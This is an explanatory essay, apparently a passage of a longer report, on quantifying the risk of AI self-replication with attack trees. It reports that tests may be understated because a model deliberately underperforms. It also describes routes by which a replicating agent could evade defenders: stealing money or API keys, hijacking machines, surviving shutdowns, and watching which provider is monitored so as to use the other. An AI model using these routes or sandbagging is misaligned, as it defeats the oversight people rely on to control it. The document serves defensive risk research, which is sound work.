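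An AI's chances of success at different steps of replication are probably correlated. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independence, and that this assumption is "rarely justified" because an AI model's capabilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Members of a criminal gang may have very different skills, but a replicating agent carries out every step with the same model, so whatever makes it strong or weak at one step is likely to affect the others.

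Much of this correlation comes from not knowing how good the agent is. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.9 chance of success at each of four required steps, or weak, with a 0.1 chance at each. Its average chance per step is 0.5, and multiplying that across all four steps gives 0.06. The true probability is 0.33, almost all of it from the possibility that the agent is strong. If a test revealed which kind of agent it was, the probability would become either 0.66 or 0.0001, and the steps could then be independent.

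Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use this idea when they apply the methodology to cyberattacks. They tie each step's probability to the AI's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, so that a better score raises many steps at once. They also ask experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has succeeded at the one before. The underlying rule is

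$$P(s_1,\ldots,s_n) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

where $s_i$ is success at step $i$. Multiplying is then correct without any assumption of independence, because each factor already allows for what came earlier.

A tree with one number per leaf cannot do this when different routes lead to the same leaf. In the replication tree, $K$ has a probability of 0.4 however the agent obtained its machines. But the owner of a hijacked machine has a reason to look for the intruder, while a provider with a paying customer does not. If $K$ fell to 0.2 after a takeover, the probability of $\{P,M,K\}$ would drop from 0.108 to 0.054, and renting with stolen money would become the best route. Here success at one step makes a later one harder, so assuming independence overstates the attacker's chance of success.

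An analyst can represent a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, by adding a node for it that influences several steps. When the cause is unclear, the analyst can instead link the steps with a copula, a mathematical function that controls how often they succeed together without changing each step's own probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests copulas for failures that affect several AI agents at once. Both methods require more estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, and the seven leaves of the replication tree have 21. Nobody has data for these 21, and guessing them may add more error than it removes.

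The possibility that tests understate the AI's abilities is still worth including as a common cause, because all the estimates depend on those tests. A test can understate an ability because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed. The probability estimates at every leaf would then be too low. In their methodology, Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other parameter once analysts include it.

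### A leaf that serves two branches

Two leaves are most strongly correlated when they are the same event. Suppose again that one break-in at a data centre, $B$, replaces both $O$ and $M$, and that it has a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that the root counts only copies of the same closed model, so public weights do not help.

The agent then needs only $B$ and $K$, and its chance is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. Working upwards from the leaves gives 0.2 for obtaining weights, $1 - 0.71 \times 0.8 = 0.432$ for obtaining compute, and $0.2 \times 0.432 \times 0.4 = 0.035$ for the root. This is less than half of 0.08 because the calculation treats the break-in as two separate events, so it can succeed for the weights and fail for the machines.

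Fault-tree analysts had already faced this problem, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues adapt one of their solutions, the binary decision diagram. The analyst puts the leaves in a fixed order and considers them one at a time. Each node of the diagram stands for one leaf and has two exits, one for success and one for failure, which lead either to further leaves or to a result for the whole tree. No path includes the same leaf twice, so a leaf can't have two different outcomes on one path.

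With public weights allowed again, the diagram for this tree needs six nodes. An analyst fills in the last column from the top row down, starting at the end of the diagram:

| Leaf | If it succeeds | If it fails | Chance of reaching the root from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | root reached | attack fails | $0.4$ |
| $S$ | go to $K$ | attack fails | $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ |
| $E$ | go to $K$ | go to $S$ | $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.16 = 0.232$ |
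| $R$ | go to $E$ | attack fails | $0.5 \times 0.232 = 0.116$ |
| $P$ | go to $R$ | attack fails | $0.9 \times 0.116 = 0.104$ |
| $B$ | go to $K$ | go to $P$ | $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.104 = 0.164$ |

The whole attack begins at $B$ and has a 0.164 chance of succeeding. If the break-in succeeds, only $K$ remains. If it fails, the agent has to use public weights on rented machines.

The calculation visits each node once, so it is fast if the diagram is small, but in the worst case the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of leaves. A good ordering of the leaves can keep the diagram compact, but finding the best one is NP-hard. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that even finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard, so no method can avoid the difficulty entirely. In practice the diagrams often stay small, and an analyst can reduce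 the work by solving each module separately.

A binary decision diagram corrects only for repeated leaves. The calculation still treats different leaves as independent, so it would not account for $B$ and $S$ depending on the same skill.

### Why a test result is not a leaf probability

Experiments are the obvious source of leaf probabilities, but their success rates do not transfer directly. The Claude and GPT models gained full control of Palisade's first target in more than 90% of runs, but the agents did not have to find the target and nobody was defending it, so it would be a mistake to set $M$ to 0.9. Jackson and colleagues similarly consider benchmarks in general to be good evidence that a capability exists but poor evidence of how likely anybody is to use it successfully.

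A test result can also be too low, because a test usually measures one attempt and a leaf covers a whole period. If each attempt succeeds with chance $p$ and the agent makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Claude Opus 4 produced a working copy in 2 of its 36 runs, or about 6%. At 6% per attempt, twenty independent attempts give a 71% chance of at least one success. A low success rate in testing can therefore still be alarming if an agent can keep trying without interruption.

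Failures can also have consequences. Suppose each failed attempt carries a chance $q$ that somebody notices and stops the agent for good. The agent reaches its next attempt only if it has failed without being stopped, so its chance becomes

$$p\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[(1-p)(1-q)\big]^i$$

With $q$ at 10%, the agent's chance of succeeding within twenty attempts falls from 71% to about 38%, and even unlimited attempts would raise it only to 39%. A defender who catches one failure in ten therefore nearly halves the agent's chance without making any single attempt harder. This is a strong argument for including detection in the estimate, but a test without a defender provides no value for $q$.

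Repeated attempts may not be independent. If 6% of servers have the only flaw the agent can exploit, its chance of at least one success is 71% over twenty attempts on different servers, but still 6% over twenty attempts on the same server. A 6% success rate in testing is consistent with both figures. An agent that learns from its failures could also have a better chance on later attempts than on the first.

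Small samples add to the uncertainty, since a step that succeeds in 2 of 36 runs could have a true success rate well below or above 6%. Analysts often express this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate between 0 and 1 is. If an analyst starts by treating every rate as equally plausible, 2 successes and 34 failures give a Beta distribution with 90% of its weight between 2.2% and 16%. Retries widen the range for the leaf. If the AI can make twenty independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is between 36% and 97%.

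### Asking experts

When a leaf has no test results, analysts ask experts to estimate its probability. Murray and co-workers describe the most detailed procedure for AI in two SaferAI papers. They define risk as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. They break the chance of success into steps.

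They collect the estimates with the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for each quantity:

- a best guess
- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- their confidence that the truth lies between the two

The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. Letting them state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people asked for a fixed 90% range tend to make it too narrow.

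The researchers connect the estimates to AI by asking experts about hypothetical models. An expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain piece of malware if a given benchmark task is the hardest its AI can reliably solve. The researchers repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty to produce a curve relating benchmark score to probability. When a new model appears, analysts can use its score to read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again.

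The researchers fit a Beta distribution to each expert's answers about a probability. They then combine the leaves by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every leaf from its distribution, calculates the root's probability, and repeats this many times to produce a range instead of a single figure. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts would cancel out that tendency.

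Getting probabilities from experts takes a lot of work. For the cyber report, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each of them, in two rounds. Murray and colleagues therefore used a language model for most of the estimation, giving it five invented expert profiles. Its probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attacks were lower, and it expressed less uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues warn that this approach could be circular, because the model making the estimates is the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

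Experts can also make the same mistake. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that they may overrate a danger because of a recent, well-publicised failure. There is a little evidence that experts catch gross errors. While developing the methodology, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three, and the reviewer objected to all three. But this was one reviewer, in a field with many past attacks to compare against. No expert has seen an AI population survive a determined search, so a false value for $K$ would be much harder to spot.

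### A narrow range from uncertain inputs

Monte Carlo simulation can make a result look more certain than its inputs are. A June 2026 assessment used a bowtie diagram, which joins a fault tree and an event tree at the same unwanted event. It put the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

The assessment has six threats, including deceptive AI, power-seeking and deliberate misuse, each with a starting probability between 10% and 20%. Two or three barriers stand against each threat, and each barrier fails between 40% and 65% of the time. For deceptive AI, the starting probability is 20% and the three barriers fail with chances of 60%, 50% and 45%, so this path contributes

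$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.027$$

The combined probability of the six paths is about 12%. The inputs came from published estimates, but the values for many of the barriers are inferences because no source gave a figure. Each input had a low, a middle and a high value, and the simulation drew from these ranges 1,000 times.

A range of three percentage points is very narrow for a forecast about 2070. It is this narrow because the assessment assumes that all the inputs vary independently, so when one threat comes out high in a draw, another usually comes out low and the errors cancel. But the inputs probably share errors. Three of the six threats have the same barrier, techniques for keeping AI aligned with human intentions, and if those techniques are worse than expected, they are worse against all three. Setting every input to the low end of its range gives about 4%, and setting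 every input to the high end gives about 30%. In the assessment's sensitivity test, moving just the six starting probabilities together shifted the result from about 8% to 18%, well outside the stated 90% range.

The published range therefore shows how much the answer varies if the guesses are independent and their ranges are right, not how far the answer might be from the truth. The same is true of any simulation of the replication tree.

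### Numbers without a track record

Nobody can check a model of AI replication against past outcomes the way an insurer can check a model of flood risk against past floods. Jackson and colleagues note that a risk model cannot be shown to be valid without outcomes to compare it with, but people build the model to prevent those outcomes.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that quantification does not work for loss of control. They accept it for cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard list of attack steps and decades of records. For loss of control, they object that there is no agreed way to divide the paths into steps, that there have been no past catastrophes, and that tests of what AI systems tend to do are too immature to supply inputs. One of them, Jakub Kryś, also worked on the cyber report, so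 the objection does not come from hostility to the method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, expect their approach to extend to loss of control, although they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

The objection is weaker for replication than for loss of control in general, because researchers have divided part of replication into steps and measured some of them, such as breaking into a machine and installing a model there. It is strongest against $K$, for which there is neither a test nor a precedent. $K$ multiplies everything else in the replication tree, so if its value could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.8, the chance at the root could be anywhere from 0.019 to 0.37. Reporting that chance as 0.185 would then imply far more precision than the estimate has.

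Rough numbers can still be useful because a defender often needs a ranking more than a total. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the same defence higher. Similarly, changing $K$ in the replication tree raises or lowers every result in proportion, so it cannot change the order of the other six leaves. Buldas and colleagues argue that, when an attack tree has patchy data, any consistent set of values is better than none because it lets an analyst ask what would happen if something changed.

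A ranking is more trustworthy if it takes a large change in the estimates to reverse it. Denying $P$ leaves a 0.040 chance of success and denying $M$ leaves 0.107, so public weights look like the better target, if a defender could do anything about them. This order holds until the chance of $O$ rises from 0.2 to about 0.55. It also holds if one skill determines success at every step, in which case denying $P$ leaves 0.2 and denying $M$ leaves 0.4. The order of $M$ and $R$ is much less robust. Raising the chance of stealing money from 0.4 to 0.45 reverses it, and no expert could tell those two values apart. An analyst should therefore report that $P$ matters more than $M$, but that the estimates are too imprecise to rank $M$ against $R$.

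Agreement between several models is weaker support than it seems, because they may share a mistake. If they all wrongly assume that the agent's skills are independent, they will all misjudge the AND nodes in the same way. Murray and colleagues concede that comparing independent estimates cannot rule out that all of them are wrong. They want to record predictions in advance for experiments that measure how much AI helps human attackers. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all the tasks in a certain benchmark, ransomware attacks per criminal group will show a large rise that security companies would notice. If the rise does not follow, something in the model is wrong. A qualitative forecast of "significantly more attacks" would be harder to refute.

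Such checks can test single steps long before anyone can test the root. A trial could show whether agents can earn enough to pay for a server, and replace the guess for $E$ with a measurement. The total would remain unverified, which matters most when a decision depends on its size. A rule against releasing any model with more than a 5% chance of replicating would permit release if $K$ were 0.04 and forbid it if $K$ were 0.8. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their cyber report for now, and those numbers rest on far more evidence than any value for $K$.

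## Agents that change route as they learn what works

A replicating agent can choose some of its steps as it goes. If it fails to pay for a server, it can look for another source of money or try to take over a machine instead. Agents in Palisade's tests made smaller switches of this kind. The cost and probability rules for attack trees mostly don't account for this, because they treat an attack as a set of steps the agent has already chosen.

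Researchers have modelled three types of attacker, which differ in how much use they make of earlier results:

- A parallel attacker chooses a set of steps and carries out all of them, whatever happens.
- A serial attacker fixes an order in advance and works through it, but skips steps that no longer matter and stops once success or failure is certain.
- A fully adaptive attacker chooses each step after seeing how all the earlier ones turned out.

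### What an agent saves by waiting

Suppose an agent has two ways to get a machine, each costing 10 and each with a 0.5 chance of success (these numbers are invented). Trying both at once costs 20 and gives a 0.75 chance of getting at least one machine. Trying the second only if the first fails gives the same chance but costs $10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 15$ on average.

The saving can be much larger under an AND node. Suppose the agent must complete two steps. Step A costs 1 and has a 0.1 chance of success, and step B costs 10 and has a 0.9 chance. The chance of completing both is 0.09 in either order. Starting with B costs $10 + 0.9 \times 1 = 10.9$ on average. Starting with A costs $1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$, because nine times out of ten A fails and the agent gives up before attempting B. If the agent can repeat the attack on fresh targets, it spends about 121 per success when it starts with B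 and about 22 when it starts with A.

If two independent steps are under an AND node, the agent should start with the one that has the lower ratio of cost to chance of failure. If they are under an OR node, it should use the ratio of cost to chance of success instead. An agent that follows the AND rule often fails at low-cost, unreliable steps and seldom reaches the high-cost ones, so a defender who watches only the high-cost steps will miss most of its attempts.

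### What each model can compute

In *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Jürgenson and Willemson give rules for the exact expected profit of a parallel attacker. If success is worth $G$ to the attacker, the chosen steps succeed together with probability $p$, and step $i$ has expected expenses $c_i$, including any penalties, the profit is

$$pG - \sum_i c_i$$

The attacker picks the set of steps with the highest profit. Finding this set can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

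Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, call the parallel model unrealistic and replace it with a serial one. A serial attacker pays for a step only on reaching it, so if $t_i$ is the chance of reaching step $i$, the profit is

$$pG - \sum_i t_i c_i$$

In one example, an attacker who wants to decrypt company secrets has four steps in a fixed order. Steps 2 and 4 are essential, but only one of steps 1 and 3 has to work. The attacker tries step 1 and then step 2, whether or not step 1 worked. If step 2 fails, the attack is over. If steps 1 and 2 both work, the attacker skips step 3 and goes to step 4.

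Jürgenson and Willemson prove that, for the same set of steps, a serial attacker has the same chance of success as a parallel one and never a lower profit. The profit is higher if every step costs something.

In the replication tree, with the invented costs and probabilities from the earlier examples, an agent that commits to all seven steps has a total cost of 32 and a 0.185 chance of success. For comparison, the table shows a serial agent that tries the steps in the order $P, O, R, S, E, M, K$.

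| Step | When the agent tries it | Chance of trying it | Cost | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$: public weights | always | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| $O$: own weights | $P$ failed | 0.10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| $R$: rent machines | it has weights | 0.92 | 2 | 1.84 |
| $S$: steal money | it has weights and $R$ worked | 0.46 | 4 | 1.84 |
| $E$: earn money | $S$ failed | 0.28 | 5 | 1.38 |
| $M$: take over machines | it has weights but renting failed | 0.65 | 9 | 5.88 |
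| $K$: survive shutdowns | it has weights and machines | 0.46 | 3 | 1.39 |

The average total is 14.1, less than half of 32, for the same 0.185 chance.

For a given order, Jürgenson and Willemson compute these chances in time that grows at most with the square of the number of leaves. Finding the best order is harder, since seven steps can be ordered in 5,040 ways and 20 steps in more than two billion billion. Kordy and colleagues report that Niitsoo later showed how to compute the best result in linear time for a "goal-oriented" attacker who follows a prescribed order.

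Even the best fixed order can be worse than choosing each step from the results so far. Suppose an agent wants copies on any two of three servers, X, Y and Z, and tries X first. Y costs 4 and has a 0.2 chance of success, while Z costs 10 and has a 0.9 chance.

| Result at X | Average further cost if Y comes next | Average further cost if Z comes next |
|---|---|---|
| success, so one more server is enough | 12.0 | 10.4 |
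| failure, so the agent needs both Y and Z | 6.0 | 13.6 |

The agent should try Z next if X worked and Y next if it didn't, which a fixed order doesn't allow. If X works half the time, the average cost after trying X is 9 for an agent that always tries Y next and 8.2 for an adaptive one. For an agent that always tries both Y and Z, the cost would be 14, so most of the adaptive agent's saving in this example comes from stopping early.

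In principle, an analyst can find the best adaptive policy by working backwards from the end of the attack. Each step is either completed, failed or not yet tried, and the analyst works out the best next step for every combination of these states. A tree with seven steps has 2,187 combinations, which a computer can handle easily, but a tree with 30 has about 200 trillion. Jürgenson and Willemson considered the fully adaptive model too complicated to analyse with the methods they had.

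Buldas and Stepanenko avoided this problem, as Kordy and colleagues describe, by computing upper limits on a fully adaptive attacker's profit instead of the exact figure. An upper limit can only err by overstating the profit, so if it is negative, no adaptive policy is profitable, provided the tree includes every route.

An analyst can get a similar limit by letting the agent retry every step as often as it likes. A step that costs $c$ and succeeds with chance $p$ then takes $1/p$ attempts and costs $c/p$ on average. A failure leaves the agent where it was, so it has no reason to change route. The ordinary rule of adding costs at AND nodes and taking the lowest at OR nodes therefore works again. With public weights, the replication tree gives 22.6 for renting with stolen money and 38.6 for taking over machines. If success is worth less than 22.6 to the agent, no policy is worth its expected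 cost, even with unlimited retries.

This is useful for analysing an attacker who weighs profit against expense, but less useful for analysing a replicating agent, because nobody knows how much it would value success.

### An index for choosing the next step

Real attackers can usually retry a step, but not forever. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, found an efficient way to compute the best policy for such an attacker. Their attack graph is a map of routes from a starting point to a target. Each link is a control, an obstacle such as a login screen. The attacker must overcome controls in series in order, but parallel branches are alternatives, like the children of an OR node.

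Each attempt on a control takes a certain amount of time. The chance of success may fall after each failure, and after a set number of failures the control locks the attacker out. In one example run, the attacker fails twice at one control, then switches to another branch and makes some progress there. It then returns to the first control, where a third failure locks it out, but it still reaches the target through the other branch.

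An attack that succeeds after time $T$ is worth $e^{-\lambda T}$, where a larger $\lambda$ penalises delay more, and a failed attack is worth nothing. Tan and colleagues note that an analyst can also interpret delay as exposure to detection. If detection happens at a constant rate $\lambda$ and ends the attack, $e^{-\lambda T}$ is the probability of remaining undetected for time $T$.

Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker can give every available control a number, its index, and always attempt the one with the highest. The index is the smallest guaranteed payoff for which the attacker would be willing to abandon that control and everything beyond it. For a control that leads straight to the target, it is

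$$c = \frac{\beta p}{1-\beta(1-p)}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\lambda \ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the time per attempt and $p$ is the current chance of success. For an earlier control, the index $\alpha$ also depends on what comes next:

$$\alpha = c\,R(\alpha)$$

Here $R(\alpha)$ is the value of continuing after this control if the attacker can still quit at any time for a payoff of $\alpha$. The index doesn't depend on how far the attacker has got in the other branches, so the method doesn't need to list every combination of successes and failures. In their tests, a standard solver failed to finish any of the networks within 15 minutes, while the new method took less than 15 seconds on each.

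### One shared step or twenty copies

One of their examples shows how an analyst can go wrong by drawing a shared step as several separate ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the attacker has two options:

- a slow attack that takes 2.5 units of time and always works
- an entry step that takes 1 unit, always works, and opens up 20 quick attacks, each of which takes 0.1 units, has a 0.1 chance of success and allows only one attempt

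For replication, the entry step might be getting into a company's network, and the quick attacks might be attempts on 20 machines inside it.

An analyst who expands this graph into separate routes gets the slow attack plus 20 chains, each with its own copy of the entry step. The attacker then seems to need a new entry for each quick attack, which makes every chain look worse than the slow attack. The formulas give these indices:

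| | Shared entry step | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| Slow attack | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Entry step | 0.177 | 0.048 |

An attacker who relies on the expanded graph chooses the slow attack, which is worth $e^{-2.5} = 0.0821$. The correct policy is to take the entry step, try the quick attacks one after another, and turn to the slow attack only if all 20 fail. Its value is

$$e^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{20} 0.1(0.9)^{i-1}e^{-0.1i} \;+\; 0.9^{20}e^{-5.5} \approx 0.1764 + 0.0005 = 0.1769$$

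The sum covers success at each quick attack, and the last term covers falling back on the slow one. Both policies always reach the target, so the difference comes entirely from speed. If the delay represents exposure to detection, the chance of finishing undetected more than doubles.

The number of quick attacks also matters. With only two, the slow attack is still the better choice, but with three or more, the attacker should start with the entry step. A defender who correctly judges each chain unattractive by itself could therefore overlook an entry step that is attractive because it leads to many chains. Adding machines behind the same entry step makes that step more attractive, even if each is as hard to break into as before.

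The efficient method works only when required steps come in a fixed order, but the replication tree has an unordered AND node at its root, because an agent can look for weights before machines or the other way round. Tan and colleagues prove that finding the best policy becomes weakly NP-hard if the graph can also contain unordered AND nodes. No known method is then fast for every case with very large numbers, although cases with small whole numbers may still be manageable.

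An analyst can fix the order of the steps, but should check how much this changes the cost. In the seven-step calculation above, requiring machines to be obtained before weights raises the average cost only from 14.1 to 14.2. In the earlier example with cheap and expensive steps, fixing the wrong order raises the cost from 2 to 10.9.

### Assumptions that an AI agent would break

Tan and colleagues assume the attacker knows beforehand the chance of success at every control. An agent on an unfamiliar network would have to estimate these chances from its own results, so some attempts would be worth making just for the information.

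They also assume that success or failure at one control doesn't change the chances at any other. This is probably the most serious problem for AI replication, because one model's skills affect every step. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of exploiting a type of flaw, but doesn't know which. Its chance on a second server with the same type of flaw starts at 0.5, then drops to 0.18 if it fails on the first server or rises to 0.82 if it succeeds. After a failure, it should prefer an unrelated method with a 0.3 chance. But if the analysis treats the two servers as independent, the chance on the second server stays at 0.5, so trying the same type of flaw again wrongly looks better.

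The graph can represent this drop when the agent retries a single control, because the chance of success can fall after each failure. But in the graph, a failure at one control can't change the chance of success at another.

In this model, the chance of success also cannot rise after a failure. This suits someone guessing a password by trying the most likely guesses first, but it is less suitable for an agent that reads an error message, corrects its program and tries again. Lockouts may also be less effective than they seem if the agent can reset the count of failed attempts by opening a new account.

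The method also assumes that the attacker works on one control at a time and that the attack ends when the attacker reaches the target. However, several copies could work on different controls at once, and $K$ requires the population to keep running after the target is reached. The method is therefore better suited to the period before the first copy starts than to the period after it.

### Looking before acting

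An agent can also learn from events it didn't cause, such as a security system breaking down. Attack-fault trees include both accidental failures and attack steps as leaves. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* gives an example of a system with two components. Each component has a 0.5 chance of having a fault, and the attacker can disable it only if it has one. Attacking a component costs 10, and disabling either one shuts down the system.

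If the attacker has to act before seeing any faults, attacking one component costs 10 and gives a 0.5 chance of success, while attacking both costs 20 and gives a 0.75 chance. If the attacker can see the faults first, the best policy is to attack one faulty component if there is one and otherwise do nothing. This also gives a 0.75 chance of success, but it never costs more than 10 and costs 7.5 on average.

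Seeing the faults therefore changes the best plan as well as its cost, because the attacker no longer has any reason to attack both components. The defender can raise the attacker's cost for a 0.75 chance of success from 7.5 to 20 by hiding which components are faulty, even without repairing any. An agent looking for vulnerable machines is in a similar position to an attacker who can see the faults if it can scan the machines with little effort before trying to break in.

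Even this small example has 256 policies, because the attacker chooses one of four attacks for each of four patterns of faults. The method avoids listing them by using a binary decision diagram that takes the tree's leaves in the order in which the attacker learns about faults and makes decisions. It turns the diagram into a Markov decision process, a model that combines choices with chance events. The calculation works backwards from the end of the diagram, averaging over the two possibilities at each fault and keeping the best choices at each attack step. For an oil pipeline, the diagram needed only 66 nodes.

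### Defenders who respond

Kordy and colleagues describe several ways to add a defender to an attack tree, including defence trees, which attach countermeasures to the leaves, and attack-defence trees, which allow them at any node. In a replication tree, a hosting company might counter $R$ with identity checks, and the agent might counter those checks with a stolen identity. Such a diagram shows which measures defeat which others, but it usually doesn't show when each side acts or what that side has observed by then.

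Timing can change whether an attack works. Brihaye, Pinchinat and Terefenko (2022), in *Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems*, describe a thief who wants to enter a building unseen through either of two doors. One guard can watch only one door at a time. The thief can't be sure of getting through a door chosen in advance, because the guard might go there and stay. But the thief can be sure of getting in by waiting to see which door the guard chooses and using the other.

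The ordinary rule for OR nodes gives the wrong answer here. If an analyst marks each door "success not guaranteed" and passes the marks up the tree, the OR node gets the same mark, even though the thief has a plan that always works. Brihaye and colleagues conclude that an analyst can't generally build a winning plan for a tree by combining winning plans for its parts. The analyst has to model both sides' positions and available moves.

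Agents that change route are harder to analyse. Brihaye and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack can succeed with some luck is NP-complete, while deciding whether the attacker has a plan that works against every response is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

A security team that can closely watch only one of two cloud providers is in the guard's position. It might be able to stop any particular attempt to rent a machine, but not an agent that notices which provider the team is watching and rents from the other. The agent has to know which provider that is, just as the thief has to see where the guard is.

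Security games model how a defender should divide limited resources when the attacker will respond to the division. In Tan and colleagues' game, the defender divides a fixed total delay among the controls before the attack starts and doesn't change the division during the attack. The attacker sees the division and follows the best adaptive policy against it, so the defender looks for the division that makes this policy worth least.

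### Choices are not fixed chances

In 2008, the US National Research Council criticised a bioterrorism risk assessment by the Department of Homeland Security for assigning fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices. An intelligent adversary's choices depend on the defences, so a new defensive measure may make a previously correct probability wrong.

Analysts can instead work out the attacker's choice from the defender's decision, an approach known as adversarial risk analysis. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) includes an example in which a defender can pay 100 to protect a computer system and would lose 200 if an attack succeeded. An attack costs the attacker 100 and brings in 200 if it works. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the system is unprotected and 0.2 if it is protected.

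| | Attacker's expected profit from attacking | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60 | attack | 160 |
| Protection | −60 | don't attack | 100 |

The defender should pay for protection, mainly because it makes attacking unprofitable. An analyst who fixed the chance of an attack at 50% would conclude the opposite, because the calculation would leave out deterrence. The expected loss would then be 80 without protection and 120 with it.

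This approach depends on a good estimate of how much success is worth to the attacker. If it were worth more than 500 instead of 200, attacking would be profitable even with protection. The defender's expected loss with protection would then be 140, so protection would save 20 instead of 60. Criminals' profits can be roughly measured, but there is no comparable figure for how much extra computing power is worth to an agent trying to finish a task.

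The same objection applies to only some of the numbers in a replication tree. If a hosting company tightens its payment checks, renting becomes less attractive, so an agent becomes more likely to attempt a break-in. The chance that an attempted break-in works can reasonably stay the same. An analyst evaluating a defence should therefore not assume that the share of agents taking each branch of an OR node stays fixed.

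### What adaptation leaves intact

Adaptation changes the order in which an agent tries the steps, but not which combinations of steps are enough to succeed. An agent that switches between routes in the replication tree must still complete one of the six minimal attacks to succeed. $K$ is still the only bottleneck, and denying every leaf in a blocking set still stops the agent.

The guard fails because the two doors form a blocking set in the tree. The defender has to block both at the same time, and being able to block either one is not enough.

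The overall chance of success, 0.185, already applies to an agent that keeps switching routes until it runs out of options, as long as it gets one attempt at each step and the outcomes are independent. Retries, learning and responsive defenders require more complex calculations, but most of these can start from the same AND and OR nodes.

Most of the difficulty with adaptive agents therefore comes from static calculation, not from the AND-OR structure. The main exception is that a basic tree treats every completed step as permanent. If a hosting company closes an agent's account, the agent has to achieve $R$ again, perhaps while its other copies are still running. Changing the numbers on the leaves can't represent this, because the tree can't show that the agent has lost something it once had.

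## Unlisted routes, feedback loops and growing populations

A blocking set stops an agent, however adaptive, only if the tree includes every route to the goal. Schneier advises analysts to have someone else add nodes to a finished tree, and to repeat this over several months if necessary. He warns that there is always a chance they forgot an attack.

The replication tree omits at least one route that researchers have described. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model the growth of AI populations mathematically. They point out that agents could steal API keys, the credentials that give software access to a model over the internet, and use them to run more agents. The AI model would run on its provider's machines, so the agents would not have to obtain the weights or a machine able to run them. An analyst looking for new ways to obtain weights or compute could easily miss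 this route because it makes both subgoals unnecessary.

### Missing alternatives and missing requirements

Leaving out a child of an OR node makes the risk estimate too low, because an extra way to succeed can't reduce the agent's chance of success. The estimate is too high if the missing child belongs to an AND node, because an extra requirement can't increase that chance.

The replication tree probably has both faults. It has no leaf for unlisted sources of compute, and none for installing the model and getting it to respond, which defeated many agents in Palisade's tests. With invented chances of 0.1 for another source of compute and 0.5 for installation, the total changes as follows:

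| Version of the tree | Chance of reaching the root |
|---|---|
| As drawn | 0.185 |
| With another source of compute | 0.203 |
| With installation as a requirement | 0.093 |
| With both | 0.102 |

If both additions are right, the original tree overstates the risk even though it is missing a route.

Jackson and colleagues report from a workshop of 22 experts that many current risk modelling methods may in effect give lower bounds, because analysts can cover only some of the possible scenarios. Omitting scenarios does lower the total, since each is another way for harm to happen. But the total is a lower bound only if the analyst has also included every requirement of the listed routes and has not overestimated the leaves. Jackson and colleagues also write that leaving out interactions between factors can lead to both underestimates and overestimates.

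The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had the same problem. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that its estimate could be too low because it may have missed some accident sequences and dealt poorly with single causes that disable several parts at once. The estimate could also be too high, because the study ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. In tree terms, it left out the requirement that the operators fail to find a way out. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melting was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated the uncertainty.

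EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, disagreed with part of this. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's figures were most likely too high, and that if they were too low, they were off by less than a factor of four. EPRI had an interest in a reassuring answer, but an incomplete tree can still give figures that are too high.

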